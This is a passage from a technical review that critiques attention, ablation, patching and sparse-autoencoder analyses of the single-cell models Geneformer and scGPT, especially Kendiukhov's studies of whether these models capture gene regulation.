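A weak predictor can still be useful if it contains something that the stronger ones lack. To test for this, Kendiukhov fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability $p$ that a given gene responds to a given knockdown:

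$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{mean} + \beta_2\,\text{variance} + \beta_3\,\text{dropout} + \beta_4\,\text{attention}$$

The data covered 280 knockdowns with 1,999 possible responders each, which makes 559,720 pairs, and 2.8 per cent of them were real responses. The model learned from four-fifths of the knockdowns and made predictions for the rest. With the three gene-level features alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004, and adding correlation instead changed it by −0.002. (A useless extra term can lower the score slightly, because the model fits noise with it.)

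The result held when the genes to be predicted were also new to the model, and when decision trees, which can capture interactions between the features, replaced the regression. The largest gain in any version of the test was 0.009 on a precision-based measure, a relative improvement of less than 4 per cent.

However, Kendiukhov's supplement shows that only 14 of the 280 knocked-down genes were transcription factors. The other 266 have no direct targets in TRRUST's sense, so most of the test does not measure whether attention edges match direct regulatory links. The same pattern appeared in both groups, but 14 genes is a small sample.

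Kendiukhov also controlled for gene-level features by propensity matching instead of regression, pairing each responder with up to five non-responders of similar mean, variance and dropout rate. If attention only gives higher scores to susceptible genes, it should not separate responders from their matched controls. Attention's AUROC fell from about 0.70 to 0.609, and correlation's fell to 0.574. Adding attention to the gene-level features again did not improve prediction in the matched data.

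The remaining 0.609 is the result hardest to reconcile with a complete absence of signal. It may reflect leftover differences between the matched genes, which are similar but not identical. But it is also an average over separate knockdowns, whereas the regression fits one coefficient to all of them together. If attention scores run higher for some knocked-down genes than for others, pooling could hide a weak signal within each knockdown. This is speculative, and even if it is right, the signal is small.

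### Could the tests have detected a real signal?

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a real effect. In the preprint, Kendiukhov conceded that the study had no decisive positive control, meaning a case with known regulatory links that the procedure demonstrably finds. Kendiukhov argued at the time that no method of inferring causal gene pairs at genome scale was good enough to serve as one. Kendiukhov added that the procedure was evidently sensitive to something, since gene-level features scored up to 0.94 and attention and correlation behaved differently in several tests. These points are reasonable, but they don't show that a real regulatory signal would have shown up in the comparison with gene-level features.

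In the journal version, Kendiukhov simulated 20 perturbations and 5,000 control cells with 300 genes, 20 of which were transcription factors with six to eight direct targets each. Adding pairwise scores to the gene-level features raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, even when indirect effects were strong and direct ones weak. When the labels for true targets were shuffled, the change ranged from −0.04 to +0.06.

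This rules out a broken procedure, but the simulation is a much easier case than the real data because Kendiukhov rescaled every simulated gene to the same variance, which removed the feature that dominates in K562. A gain of 0.52 is possible only if the gene-level features alone score below 0.5. In the real data they score 0.895, so even a perfect pairwise score could add at most 0.105. A more demanding control would plant weak links in data where variance still predicts the response, and measure how weak they can be before the test misses them.

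Kendiukhov also reports a control on real data. For nine transcription factors with at least four usable targets in TRRUST, layer 13 of Geneformer ranked known targets above other genes with a mean AUROC of 0.654 (95 per cent interval 0.594 to 0.717), and all nine factors scored above 0.5. This is decent evidence that attention carries some information about known targets. The control involves no knockdowns, so it doesn't show that the knockdown test is sensitive. The other genes were not matched for expression, so susceptibility, or something like it, could inflate these scores as well.

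### Other cell types

Attention performed best on the RPE1 half of the Replogle screen, where it clearly beat correlation over more than a thousand knockdowns. This might suggest that Geneformer had learned something about regulation in these cells, so Kendiukhov repeated the whole set of tests in RPE1. The table uses attention from layer 13 for K562 and layer 15 for RPE1.

| Score or test (AUROC) | K562 | RPE1 |
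|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Mean expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.866 |
| The three gene-level features together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change when correlation is added | −0.002 | −0.0006 |
| Attention after matching | 0.609 | 0.568 |
| Correlation after matching | 0.574 | 0.561 |

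Attention's lead over correlation in RPE1 nearly vanished after matching. Most likely, as Kendiukhov suggests, attention in these cells is a better proxy for susceptibility. The higher figure of 0.942 is probably due to the RPE1 analysis covering 3,290 genes instead of 2,000. Many of the extra genes vary little, so they are easy to recognise as non-responders.

Whether attention outperforms correlation also depends on which genes are scored. When Kendiukhov rescored 418 RPE1 knockdowns using only the 2,000 most variable genes, attention led correlation by 0.168, whereas it had trailed by 0.024 on a longer gene list. This reversal makes the comparison a poor basis for claims about what a model has learned.

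In another K562 dataset with 77 usable perturbations, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65. Kendiukhov labels these data CRISPRa, a method that raises a gene's activity instead of lowering it, and concludes that the type of perturbation matters. The label looks like a mistake, since the preprint cites Adamson and colleagues for the data, and their study is known for its CRISPRi screens. If so, the result shows variation between two knockdown datasets. Primary T cells and neurons grown from stem cells each provided only seven usable perturbations, too few to conclude much.

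A model with separate attention for DNA, for RNA and between the two may do better. *Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) describes such a model. On K562 knockdown data, with five genes held out entirely, the model recovered the regulatory network of the transcription factor GFI1B with 6.6-fold enrichment over chance. Susceptible genes respond to almost any perturbation, so this enrichment needs the same comparison with gene-level features before it counts as evidence of specific regulation.

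### Is attention just co-expression?

According to the preprint's title, attention "captures co-expression rather than unique regulatory signal", but two of the preprint's analyses appear to give conflicting results on this point. After statistical correction, attention loses 76 per cent of its agreement with TRRUST in one analysis but keeps 97 per cent in the other.

The 76 per cent comes from residualisation. Kendiukhov trained a model to predict each pair's attention score from expression covariates, such as how active the genes are, and kept only the part it could not predict:

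$$r_{ij} = S_{ij} - \hat{S}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the attention score for genes $i$ and $j$, and $\hat{S}(x_i, x_j)$ is the score predicted from their covariates. The AUROC of attention scores for TRRUST links fell from 0.66 to 0.54, while that of correlation scores, treated the same way, fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. In RPE1, attention lost about 88 per cent of its above-chance signal.

When Kendiukhov controlled only for the co-expression of the two genes in each pair, the correlation between attention and TRRUST membership fell from 0.363 to 0.353, which is 97 per cent of its original value.

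Both results can be true. Suppose that Geneformer puts more attention on abundant genes, and that TRRUST lists mostly abundant genes because they are easier to study. Attention will agree with TRRUST even if the model encodes no information about particular gene pairs. Subtracting what abundance predicts removes this agreement. Holding co-expression constant barely reduces it, because the expression of two abundant genes need not rise and fall together.

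The preprint's title therefore names the wrong confound. Attention scores correlate only moderately with co-expression (0.31 to 0.42), and their overlap with TRRUST comes mainly from properties of single genes. Kendiukhov says much the same in the supplement, and the journal version has a new title. The analyses used different layers, 13 for the 76 per cent figure and 15 for the 97 per cent figure, so some uncertainty remains. If real targets tend to be abundant because they are regulated, residualising on abundance also removes part of the true signal.

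### Which layers and which transcription factors

Attention pooled over a whole model tends to agree poorly with the databases, but so do other methods. On 500 brain cells, Kendiukhov found AUROCs between 0.518 and 0.526 for attention, correlation, mutual information and two dedicated network-inference algorithms, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2. Because all five methods scored close to chance (0.5), the test gives little evidence against attention in particular.

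Separating the layers is more informative. These are the scores of Geneformer's attention in K562 control cells, with layers numbered from 0 to 17:

| Layer | Protein interactions (STRING) | Regulation (TRRUST) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.691 |
| 4 | 0.546 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| 13 | 0.574 | 0.708 |
| 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| 16 | 0.475 | 0.733 |
| 17 | 0.485 | 0.664 |
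| Correlation, for comparison | 0.562 | 0.649 |

Kendiukhov describes a hierarchy, with protein interactions in early layers and regulation in late ones. Both trends are statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the best layers beat correlation. But the protein-interaction signal is mostly concentrated in layer 0, since it drops to 0.517 in layer 1 and never fully recovers, while the regulatory signal is already at 0.691 in layer 1. It would be more accurate to say that the protein-interaction signal is strongest in the first layer and the regulatory signal in the last third than to describe a gradual shift from one to the other. The regulatory signal is also stronger in later layers in brain cells, where layers 12 to 17 scored 0.63 to 0.69 and earlier ones 0.51 to 0.62.

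The regulatory scores are based on only 175 TRRUST pairs, and some of the agreement reflects how many targets each transcription factor has. If a factor has many recorded targets and high attention scores overall, its pairs will rank well even if the model doesn't pick out the right targets. To measure this effect, Kendiukhov shuffled the links while keeping the number of links per gene the same. Layer 13's AUROC in K562 was 0.66, only slightly above the shuffled average of 0.63.

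Averages can also hide a few transcription factors for which attention works well. In immune cells, 7 of 18 factors had an AUROC reliably above 0.5 when Kendiukhov resampled the cells, but four of the seven had only one or two known targets in the data. LEF1 scored 0.997 because its single target ranked near the top. Resampling cells shows that this rank is stable, but it doesn't show that the model would find LEF1's other targets. The evidence is stronger for PPARG (0.900, ten targets), EGR1 (0.852, nine) and GATA1 (0.842, eighteen). Master regulators of cell identity seemed to do better than other factors, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

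These may not be attention scores. They are labeled attention-derived in one part of the supplement, but what seems to be the same analysis, with the same 18 factors and 61 links, is described elsewhere as a test of correlation scores. The nine-factor control in the journal version is better evidence because it definitely used attention and required at least four targets per factor. In RPE1, however, the average over 54 factors was only 0.559, and results varied widely between factors.

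### Scoring within cell states

Kendiukhov also proposes a way to extract better networks, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability. It rests on an argument about dilution. Suppose GATA3 regulates some gene only in T cells, which make up 200 of the 1,000 cells in a sample, and that the edge between them has a strength of 0.5 in those cells and zero elsewhere. If $n_1$ of $N$ cells contain a link of strength $\rho_1$, the pooled strength is roughly

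$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1 = \frac{200}{1000} \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

A meaningless edge with a strength of 0.2 in every cell would now rank higher. The fix is to cluster the cells by their embeddings, score every pair within each cluster, and keep each pair's highest or average score.

The evidence that dilution harms attention in practice is weak. When Kendiukhov increased the number of kidney cells given to scGPT from 200 to 1,000, the top-ranked edges matched TRRUST less well in all nine runs. But those edges contained almost no known links to begin with, because TRRUST lists only 51 of the roughly 3.7 million candidate pairs. The AUROC over the full ranking rose from 0.86 to 0.93 by 3,000 cells.

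Both versions of the study report that the method improved network recovery by up to 1.85 times in brain tissue, but in the supplement this figure comes from a simulation of 600 cells in six states. There the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links found, rose from 0.486 to 0.900. Kendiukhov built the simulation around state-specific links and gave the method the correct state of every cell. In a test built on blood-cell data, the method found all 22 known links and pooled scoring found 19, a gain of 1.16 times that narrowly missed significance after correction. In another simulation, with the mix of cell types found in immune tissue, the advantage shrank as the sample grew and was gone by 5,000 cells.

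The preprint's methods section also describes the scores within each cluster as Spearman correlations, not attention weights. The main reported gain is therefore weak evidence about attention, or about anything in Geneformer and scGPT other than the embeddings used to form the clusters. A separate test applied the method to Geneformer's attention in 497 brain cells. Even with the best of several scoring variants chosen for each layer, the AUROC for TRRUST links rose by at most 0.060, in layer 8, and did not rise in layer 13. Using layer 13 alone, without clustering, helped far more, scoring 0.694 compared with 0.543 for attention pooled from all layers.

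## Removing heads and layers: what ablation and patching show

An attention head can match TRRUST closely and still have no influence on what Geneformer predicts. To test this, a researcher has to change the head while the model runs and check whether the predictions change.

### Ways to change a running model

To ablate a part of a network, such as a head, an MLP or a single feature, researchers replace its output with something uninformative and measure the change in some score $M$:

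$$\text{effect}(c) = M_{\text{intact}} - M_{\text{part } c \text{ replaced}}$$

$M$ might be the logit of CD3E at the blank in the T cell, or the model's accuracy over many cells. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists three common replacements for the activation $f(x)$ that a part computes on input $x$. The table adds uniform attention, which applies only to heads and leaves the value vectors unchanged.

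| Intervention | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $f(x) \leftarrow 0$ | Does the score depend on this part's output at all? |
| Mean ablation | $f(x) \leftarrow$ the average of $f$ over a dataset | Does the score depend on how the output varies between inputs? |
| Uniform attention | each of the $n$ weights $\leftarrow 1/n$ | Does it matter which genes the head attends to? |
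| Activation patching | $f(x) \leftarrow f(\tilde{x})$, taken from another input $\tilde{x}$ | Does this part carry the difference between the two inputs? |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching can give very different results for the same head. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to CD3E's logit in the T cell, 1.6 in the average cell and 0.4 in a B cell, and no later part of the model reacts to the change. Zero ablation then gives an effect of 2.0, mean ablation 0.4, and patching in the B cell's activation 1.6. Zero ablation makes the head look important for this T cell, although most of the contribution it removes is also present in the average cell. It can also give later layers input unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

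Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate patching on a vision transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. They ran the model on a recording of rain but replaced the output of the first block's MLP with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction switched. The prediction also switched when they patched the MLP in the second or third block instead. This is good evidence that the early MLPs carry information that distinguishes the two sounds, though an MLP so close to the input may just be passing on most of the recording.

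Patching is more awkward in Geneformer because a gene's position depends on its rank. GATA3 may come first in one cell and fortieth in another, so copying an activation from the same position would usually insert a different gene's activation. Matching by gene avoids this, but the copied activation also carries information about the gene's rank in the other cell.

Patching every head separately takes one run per head, or 324 runs per pair of cells in the largest Geneformer. A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, uses the gradient of the score:

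$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(x)} \cdot \big(f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\big)$$

This takes two forward runs and one backward run for all heads together. It assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations, so it can be inaccurate where the network is strongly non-linear.

There is also a statistical argument for intervening. In Kendiukhov's simulations, detecting a signal took 44.4 per cent as many cells with patching as with attention. The number of cells needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so a ratio 1.5 times as high would give this saving ($1/1.5^2 = 0.444$). Patching's advantage shrank as extreme values became more common, and almost disappeared when they inflated the noise more than threefold. Estimates from real data also mostly favoured patching, but with wide confidence intervals.

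### When a null result means something

If removing a head lowers the score, either the score depended on that head or removing it disrupted the model. If the score stays the same, the head may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may do the same job. The head's output may also have been close to zero already, or the software may have failed to remove the head.

Researchers therefore check an intervention's fidelity, meaning whether it changed the computation. They run the same cells through the intact and altered models and compare the internal vectors and the logits. A large difference shows that the intervention changed the computation, but not that the change could have affected the quantity the researchers scored. This limitation matters a great deal for the main ablation study of Geneformer.

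### Removing Geneformer's heads

Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention weights recovered TRRUST links. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.58. If the top-ranked heads hold regulatory knowledge that matters for predicting knockdowns, removing them should lower the AUROC for the 280 K562 knockdowns from its baseline of 0.704.

Removing the top heads barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.704 without the top five or top ten, 0.703 without the top 20 and 0.701 without the top 50. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop. Replacing the top heads' attention with uniform weights also made almost no difference, and removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 made none.

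| Intervention | Size of the change in AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 5 TRRUST heads | 0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Remove the top 10 | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| Remove the top 20 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| Remove the top 50 | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| Remove 10 random heads | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| Remove 20 random heads | 0.0071 | below $10^{-8}$ |
| Remove 50 random heads | 0.0002 | 0.35 |
| Remove the bottom 5 TRRUST heads | 0.0025 (a rise) | 0.005 |
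| Remove all 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 | none given |
| Uniform attention, top 10 | 0.0002 | 0.052 |
| Uniform attention, 10 random heads | 0.0032 | below 0.001 |
| Remove the MLP in layer 8 | 0.0053 | below $10^{-4}$ |
| Remove the MLP in layer 15 | 0.0000 | none given |
| Remove the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 | none given |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, and that the computation behind the predictions is spread redundantly across the network. In the abstract of a later version, Kendiukhov repeats that removing regulatory heads does no damage "across three independent intervention channels" (head removal, uniform attention and MLP removal).

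The comparison with random heads is less reliable than it sounds. Removing 50 random heads changed the AUROC by only 0.0002, a tenth of the change from removing the top 50 TRRUST heads. In an earlier round, only one of three random sets had a clear effect. The result seems to depend on which heads are drawn, so the study would need many draws of each size to estimate the typical effect.

The zeros in the table are a more serious problem. Redundant parts rarely compensate perfectly, so removing three MLPs should shift the score at least slightly. Yet the list of statistical tests in Kendiukhov's supplement gives a change of zero to four decimal places and no p-value, probably because the usual test for paired differences cannot produce a meaningful p-value when every difference is zero.

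### Which layer supplied the score?

According to the supplement's summary of its analyses, the ablation study's score comes from attention edges. Kendiukhov removed a part of Geneformer, extracted the attention weights again, and checked how well they ranked the genes that respond to each knockdown. The study did not score Geneformer's output.

This matters because a transformer computes its layers in order. The attention weights in layer 13 depend on the residual stream from layers 0 to 12, so they can't be changed by layer 14 or by the MLP in layer 13, which runs after that layer's attention step. If the score came from layer 13, removing any of these later parts would leave it exactly the same, however important they are to the model.

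Neither the main text nor the supplement identifies the layer that the edges came from, but if they came from a single layer, the results narrow it to layers 9 to 13. Removing the MLP in layer 8 changed the score, so the layer must come after 8. Removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 changed nothing, so it can't come after 13. Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 in advance for the main knockdown test, where its attention scored 0.704, the same as the baseline here.

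Kendiukhov also tried a second ranking of the heads, which multiplied each head's TRRUST score by its layer's score on the knockdown data. Removing the top five or top ten heads on this list had exactly zero effect. Layer 13 would also explain these zeros. Late layers score highest on the knockdown data, so all ten heads may lie beyond layer 13.

The identification of layer 13 is still an inference, which the analysis code would settle. The supplement's numbering is not entirely consistent, since it mentions a layer 18 although the layers run from 0 to 17. But an error of one in the numbering would not make the exact zeros informative, because they depend only on the scored attention coming before the parts that Kendiukhov removed.

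The fidelity checks don't show whether the interventions changed the attention weights that produced the score. They covered the six interventions that used uniform attention or removed MLPs, and compared only hidden states and logits. Of the six, removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 changed the hidden states most, with a maximum cosine distance of 0.190, but did not change the score. Removing the MLP in layer 8 changed the hidden states least, with a distance of 0.023, yet it changed the score. This pattern is what one would expect if the scored attention comes before the late MLPs, and would be strange if the model had backups for them.

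Even the direction of the layer 8 result is unclear. The supplement describes it as a drop, but the recorded value would be a rise under the sign convention that its list of tests uses for head removal. Either way, the result shows that the score can respond to a change early in the network.

### What remains of the claim about regulatory heads

If the score came from layer 13, the MLP results and the removal of layer 14 are not evidence of redundancy. The comparison between TRRUST heads and random heads would also be unfair, because removing a head can affect layer 13's attention only if the head is in an earlier layer. Thirteen of the 18 layers are earlier, so about 14 of 20 random heads should be in them. The top-ranked TRRUST heads probably include fewer from those layers, because agreement with TRRUST is strongest in the late layers. Removing random heads could then do more damage purely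 because of their position.

Some of the top-ranked heads seem to lie early enough to affect the score, since removing the top 20 or top 50 changed it slightly. For those heads, the result shows only that the attention in layer 13 ranks responding genes about equally well without them. But much of that ranking reflects how readily a gene responds to any knockdown, so the score would be a poor test of regulatory knowledge even if every head could affect it.

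The only evidence about Geneformer's actual output comes from the fidelity checks, and it suggests the opposite. Making attention uniform in the top ten TRRUST heads changed the logits 23 times as much as doing so in ten random heads. Part of the difference may again be due to position, because a late head has fewer layers between it and the output, and a change in the logits does not necessarily make the output worse. Still, such a large difference makes it hard to call these heads dispensable.

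Kendiukhov also suggests that the relevant computation takes place in the value vectors and MLPs instead of the attention patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing MLPs reportedly had no effect, and if the scored layer was 13, the experiment can't show what the late MLPs do.

A fairer test would measure performance at the network's output, such as Geneformer's accuracy at predicting masked genes, and compare the effect of removing each TRRUST head with that of removing random heads from the same layer. To test for regulation specifically, it would also have to separate masked genes whose known regulators are present in the cell from similar genes whose regulators are absent. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy would show only that the heads help with prediction in general.

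### When effects do not add up

Redundancy remains a real possibility, and removing parts one at a time is a bad way to detect it. For example, a model might have two parts with outputs $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and a final output of $\max(a, b)$. Removing either part alone leaves the final output at 1, an effect of 0, so someone who tested the parts separately would conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the final output to 0, an effect of 1.

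Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect fairly between the parts. A part's Shapley value is the drop in output when it is removed, averaged over all possible orders of removing the parts one by one. Removing $a$ first leaves the output unchanged, and then removing $b$ lowers it by 1. In the other order, the two drops are swapped. Each part has a Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the total effect.

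Removing parts one at a time can also overstate their importance. If the output is $\min(a, b)$, removing either part lowers it from 1 to 0, but removing both also lowers it by only 1. Each part's Shapley value is again 0.5. The same overstatement occurs whenever one part feeds another in a chain, because removing either one breaks the chain.

Kendiukhov gives a general formula for the error. If $e_i$ is the measured effect of part $i$ alone and $\phi_i$ its Shapley value, then

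$$e_i = \phi_i - \sum_{G} \frac{\mu(G)}{|G|} + \text{noise}$$

where $G$ runs over all groups of two or more parts that include $i$, $|G|$ is the number of parts in the group, and $\mu(G)$ is the portion of the group's joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. In the $\max$ example, the only group is the pair, with $\mu = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. The error is $-1/2$, the gap between a measured effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5. In the $\min$ example $\mu = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, and the error is $+1/2$.

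With hundreds of heads, nobody can measure every group, since the number of groups doubles with each head added. It is much easier to check how far the separate effects fall short of the total effect, $TE$, or exceed it:

$$R = TE - \sum_i e_i, \qquad A = \max\big(0,\; |R| - 1.96\,\text{SE}(R)\big)$$

$R$ is the gap, and $A$ is a cautious lower bound on its size that allows for sampling error. In the $\max$ example without noise, both are 1.

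Kendiukhov computed this bound for patching experiments on heads and MLPs in scGPT, using immune, kidney and lung tissue. It was positive in 10 of 16 run pairs. Its median was 0.725 times the total effect, so in a typical case the sum of the separate effects differed from the total by nearly three quarters of the total's size. The 16 pairs come from only six runs, so they are not independent, and the ratio can also be large because the total effect is small. Still, gaps this large make it hard to trust a list of the most important heads.

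Layers that feed one another will produce non-additivity in a transformer trained on any data, so non-additivity in the model is not a sign of interactions between genes, although Kendiukhov describes it as a problem for "contexts with complex regulatory interactions". Kendiukhov later ablated larger combinations of parts in Geneformer, and *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) again reports heavy redundancy.

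### How much of a ranking survives

A ranking certificate marks the pairs of parts whose order is safe under an assumed limit on how far interactions could have shifted each measured effect. Suppose head A has a measured effect of 0.30 and head B has one of 0.20. If interactions could have shifted each figure by up to 0.04, A still ranks above B in the worst case, at 0.26 against 0.24. If they could have shifted each by up to 0.06, the order might be reversed.

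In the scGPT experiments, only 6.7 per cent of pairs had a certificate guaranteeing their order at the lowest reported setting of the assumed error. When Kendiukhov tripled that setting, the share fell to 0.3 per cent. In a ranking of scGPT's 96 heads, which form 4,560 pairs, these shares would be about 305 and 15 pairs. A pair without a certificate may still be in the right order, so the shares measure only what the experiments can guarantee.

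The effects of individual parts also varied between tissues. Rank correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.71, and only two of six comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing. A head that looks important in kidney cells may not in lung cells, either because the model treats the tissues differently or because the datasets differ technically.

Shapley values are the obvious remedy, and researchers can estimate them by sampling some of the possible orderings of the components. In Kendiukhov's simulations, Shapley estimates had a correlation of 0.789 with the true ranking, compared with 0.412 for the components' separate effects. As Kendiukhov acknowledges, the simulated data followed the theory's assumptions, so the result confirms that the method is consistent but doesn't show how much it would help on a trained model.

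### What patching one part at a time can miss

Interactions can also stay hidden even when every separate measurement is accurate. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse the case where part A feeds part B. They summarise the two outputs as numbers $a$ and $b$, with clean values $a_0$ and $b_0$. In the simplest case, which is linear, $b = ma + c$ unless someone intervenes on B.

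Patching A moves both numbers, because B recomputes its output. Patching B moves only $b$. Now add the following term to any theory of how the output depends on $a$ and $b$:

$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The second bracket is zero when the researcher patches only A, and the first is zero when the researcher patches only B, so the theories with and without $g$ predict the same result for every experiment on a single part. For example, with $a_0 = 1$, $m = 1$ and $c = 0$, patching A to 3 also moves $b$ to 3, so $g = 2 \times 0 = 0$. Only patching both parts together, say to $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, gives a different value, $g = 2 \times (-2) = -4$.

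The number of theories that patching cannot detect grows with the number of parts. For two parts, a cubic polynomial has ten coefficients, and patching one part at a time can determine at most seven combinations of them, which leaves 30 per cent undetermined. For five parts, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and the experiments determine 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4 per cent undetermined. These figures hold for linear connections. If the connection involves a softmax, every polynomial interaction is at least partly detectable.

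Trained networks are less extreme than the linear case. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of three language models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and found no cubic interaction that was completely invisible to single patches. But in 171 runs, patching two parts together made the interaction they had predicted from the connection more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square. A single patch may therefore contain some evidence of an interaction, but too little to distinguish from noise.

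They also propose a direct test of whether B's effect stays the same after A changes. If $y(a, b)$ is the output with both parts held at chosen values, and a prime marks a replacement value, the test compares B's effect in the two situations:

$$\big[y(a', b') - y(a', b_0)\big] - \big[y(a_0, b') - y(a_0, b_0)\big]$$

The result is zero if B contributes the same amount whether or not A is removed. For $\max(a, b)$ with clean values of 1 and replacement values of 0, it is $(0 - 1) - (1 - 1) = -1$. The result is nonzero because each component can back up the other, which removing them one at a time does not show.

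Kadu and colleagues ran the test on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, found similarly small changes. Effects measured separately can therefore be trustworthy in some circuits, although Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads remains unresolved. The difference from the scGPT figures may be due as much to the tasks as to the models. The GPT-2 task has one right answer and a known circuit, whereas the scGPT experiments measured every available head or MLP on a behaviour that nobody had isolated first.

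## Breaking activations into sparse features

Heads and MLPs are easy to remove from a model, but they may be poor units for describing what it represents. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a head presumably can too. Language model researchers have therefore turned to studying directions in activation vectors instead, and since 2024 others have applied the same method to models of proteins and cells.

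### More concepts than dimensions

A vector of 1,152 numbers, like the one Geneformer keeps for each gene, has room for 1,152 directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more concepts than this by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

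$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n$$

Here $n$ is the length of the vector $x$, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input.

The scheme works only because so few features are active at once. For example, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel and the vector is zero. Gene programmes may suit this scheme because most are inactive in most cells.

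### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Nobody knows the directions $f_j$ in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that estimates them by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a common type, TopK, on both Geneformer and scGPT:

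$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - \mu) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad s = \text{TopK}_k(h), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + \mu$$

The encoder subtracts the average activation $\mu$ and scores every feature in the dictionary. The TopK step keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error, $L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

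Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The encoder uses the same directions, and $k$ is 1. An activation that differs from the average by (1, 2) gets scores of 1, 2, 2.2 and −0.4. Only the third feature stays active, so the reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), and the loss is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. If the dictionary had only the first two directions, the loss would be 1.

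Without a limit on active features, infinitely many combinations of the four directions would reproduce (1, 2) exactly, and nothing in training would favor a meaningful one. Older autoencoders set negative scores to zero and, instead of a fixed limit, use a penalty, $\lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$, that grows with the total strength of the active features.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder's input and target are the same vector, so its features describe what is present at one point in the network, not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder, sparsity step and decoder, but its target is the output of an MLP:

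$$L = \big\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \big(W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}_k(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the MLP's input and writes one direction to its output, which makes links between layers easy to calculate. If an early feature writes (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream and a later one reads (1, 0), the direct link between them has a weight of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Apart from some rescaling, this weight is the same for every input. The effect of one autoencoder feature on another also runs through the MLPs in between, so it changes with the input and researchers have to measure it each time. However, a transcoder only approximates the MLP, and the approximation may fail on the behaviour being studied.

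### How a feature gets its name

Training produces numbered directions without labels. To name them, Kendiukhov listed the 20 genes on which each feature was most strongly active on average. The next step compared each list with five databases: Gene Ontology, STRING, TRRUST, and the pathway collections KEGG and Reactome. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one, $x$, arising by chance:

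$$p = \sum_{i \ge x} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

$N$ is the number of genes in the comparison, $K$ the number in the pathway, and $n$ the length of the list. If a pathway contains 100 of 5,000 genes, a random list of 20 genes should include 0.4 of them on average. The probability of finding five is about 1 in 30,000. A feature counted as annotated if at least one database term remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

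Some of the resulting names are convincing. One feature in Geneformer's first layer is most active on CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, all genes involved in cell division. Another, whose top genes include ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1, has the label "B cell activation". But the activations came from K562 cells, which are not B cells, and JAK1 carries signals in many cell types. The label is the best match in the databases, which may not be what the feature represents.

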